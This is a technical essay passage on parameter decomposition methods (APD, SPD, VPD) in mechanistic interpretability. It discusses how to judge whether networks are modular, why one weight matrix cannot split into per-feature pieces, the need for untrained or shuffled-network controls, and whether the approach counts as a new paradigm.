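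Researchers can reduce one of these faults by accepting more of another, so they have to consider them together. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 perpendicular contributions of equal size. Keeping any ten leaves 90 per cent of the squared error, and keeping 50 leaves half. If five of the contributions instead make up the entire output, keeping the largest ten leaves no error. As researchers keep more components, the error would therefore fall slowly for an integrated network and steeply for a modular one.

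Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) plot error against the number of active units to compare VPD with transcoders. VPD had less error for a given number of active units under three ways of counting them, though its lead disappeared when they trained the methods for the same objective. The comparison helps to choose a method, but it doesn't show how steep the curve must be for the network to count as modular.

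Nobody has fixed in advance a threshold at which a network would fail. By one measure VPD's language model looks modular, since an average position uses about 2 per cent of the subcomponents, but the remaining errors and the damage an adversary can do make the result less clear. Either the network or the training method may also be at fault for a disappointing result. The developers usually blame the method, often with good reason, since SPD succeeded on toy models where APD had struggled. But if they always blame the method, no result can count against the assumption that networks are modular.

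A criterion treated as a definition still needs a threshold, and it can include one. A doctor can define a fever as a temperature above 38 degrees and then find that a patient doesn't have one. Similarly, researchers could define mechanisms as components that meet all four requirements to a stated degree, and they would still have to check whether a particular network has any. Failure is impossible only under the version that accepts the lowest total loss, however high it is.

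### A matrix that stays in one piece

SPD has already found parts of networks that don't divide, such as the 2×2 identity matrix in the five-feature toy model. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a larger version, which compresses 40 features into ten dimensions, and SPD returned ten subcomponents for its identity matrix. Almost all of them should matter on every input, so this matrix too is best understood as one component.

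The more surprising case is the outgoing matrix on which APD and SPD disagreed. Some algebra shows why a hundred clean pieces were never possible. Let $h_i$ be the pattern that feature $i$ produces on the 50 neurons. A piece that serves only feature $i$ would have to read a direction $v_i$ for which

$$v_i\cdot h_i\neq0,\qquad v_i\cdot h_j=0\quad\text{for every } j\neq i.$$

If every feature had its own piece that responded to no other feature, no feature's pattern could be a linear combination of the others. But 50 neurons allow at most 50 such patterns, so 100 pieces can't each respond to only their own feature.

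The researchers could still push SPD towards APD's answer by giving the penalty on causal importance too much weight. SPD then split the outgoing matrix into roughly one subcomponent per feature, but many of these subcomponents also had small importance values for other features, and the outputs became inaccurate. Both problems were visible signs that the weight was too high.

This is good evidence that the method can yield the result that something does not decompose. Whether that result counts as a failure depends on whether the criterion is a definition or a test of modularity. If it is a definition, the outgoing matrix has one mechanism of rank 50 and the method has succeeded, but if it is a test, the matrix fails it. The same would be true of a network in which every component was always active. Sharkey told Filan that he would accept the whole network as the answer there, which suggests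 that the criterion is a definition. But the VPD paper says that calling a whole network one big component would mean declaring the work finished without decomposing anything.

### The missing control

A network with no learned structure would make a useful comparison. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) includes untrained networks in a related experiment, in which the language model Claude tries to work out what small networks do by reading their weights. The prompt always allows Claude to answer that the weights are random. According to the paper, a correct answer "means something only if a wrong answer was possible". If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, it must be relying on its expectations rather than the weights.

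No one seems to have published a parameter decomposition of an untrained or random network. Such a control would be useful because some weights go unused for reasons unrelated to learning. In a random layer with ReLUs, about half the neurons output zero on a typical input, and the weights that feed only those neurons can often be removed without effect. The choice of inputs can also make a decomposition look neat, as it may have done in the model with a hundred functions. The control would show how much of a decomposition's minimality and simplicity comes from the architecture and the data rather than from what the network learned.

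Researchers would have to choose the control carefully. An untrained language model gives every word almost the same probability, so removing most of its weights hardly changes its predictions. With only two possible words, for example, the model might give them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If removing all the weights makes both probabilities 0.5, the divergence from the original predictions is only about 0.0002. By this measure the untrained model would look extremely modular, because it would seem to need none of its weights.

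Better controls would be networks that make confident predictions without having learned any general procedure. One could shuffle the entries within each trained matrix and rescale the result until its predictions are as confident as the original's, or train a network to memorise random answers. If VPD described these networks with as few components and as little error as a normally trained one, we could infer little about mechanisms from its low component counts. If it needed far more components, that would be some of the strongest evidence yet that training produces separable parts.

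*Same Fix, Different Weights* also shuffles the order of a network's neurons without changing what the network computes. This would be a poor test here because the losses for parameter decomposition don't depend on neuron order. A good decomposition of the original network therefore becomes an equally good one of the shuffled network.

### Is this a new paradigm?

Braun and colleagues call APD "a fundamental shift in mechanistic interpretability" because it studies a network through its parameters instead of its activations. Supporters have suggested that parameter decomposition could supply part of a new paradigm, in the historian Thomas Kuhn's sense of a field's shared concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. They add that it doesn't amount to one yet. Their case rests largely on its formal definition of a mechanism. Earlier work treated features as the basic units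 of a network without agreeing on what a feature is, whereas parameter decomposition defines features in terms of mechanisms.

Critics reply that the same argument works for activations. One could define a mechanism as a circuit of directions in activation space, define a feature as whatever property of the input activates such a circuit, and present this as a new paradigm called activation decomposition. They also question the claim that no mechanism can be missing if the components add up to the weights. Researchers might explain a thousand small components and be left with a large one they can't explain, much as dictionary learning leaves part of the activations unexplained. Supporters accept that the approach keeps most earlier ideas but say it should resolve particular problems with them, such as feature splitting.

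The critics are right that defining features by mechanisms does not by itself amount to a shift, since any method can define its terms in that order. The more distinctive requirement is that every piece be made of weights the original network could have had and be removable when the network doesn't need it. But *Weights Read and Write Features* already weakens this contrast, since it relies on activations and still calls its pieces mechanisms.

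Parameter decomposition researchers check their components in ways that don't depend on accepting their definition of a mechanism. They compare the components with hand-built networks and with circuits found by other methods, and they expect edits to have the effects they predicted. If they judged mechanisms only by their own definition, outsiders could hardly say that they had found the wrong ones.
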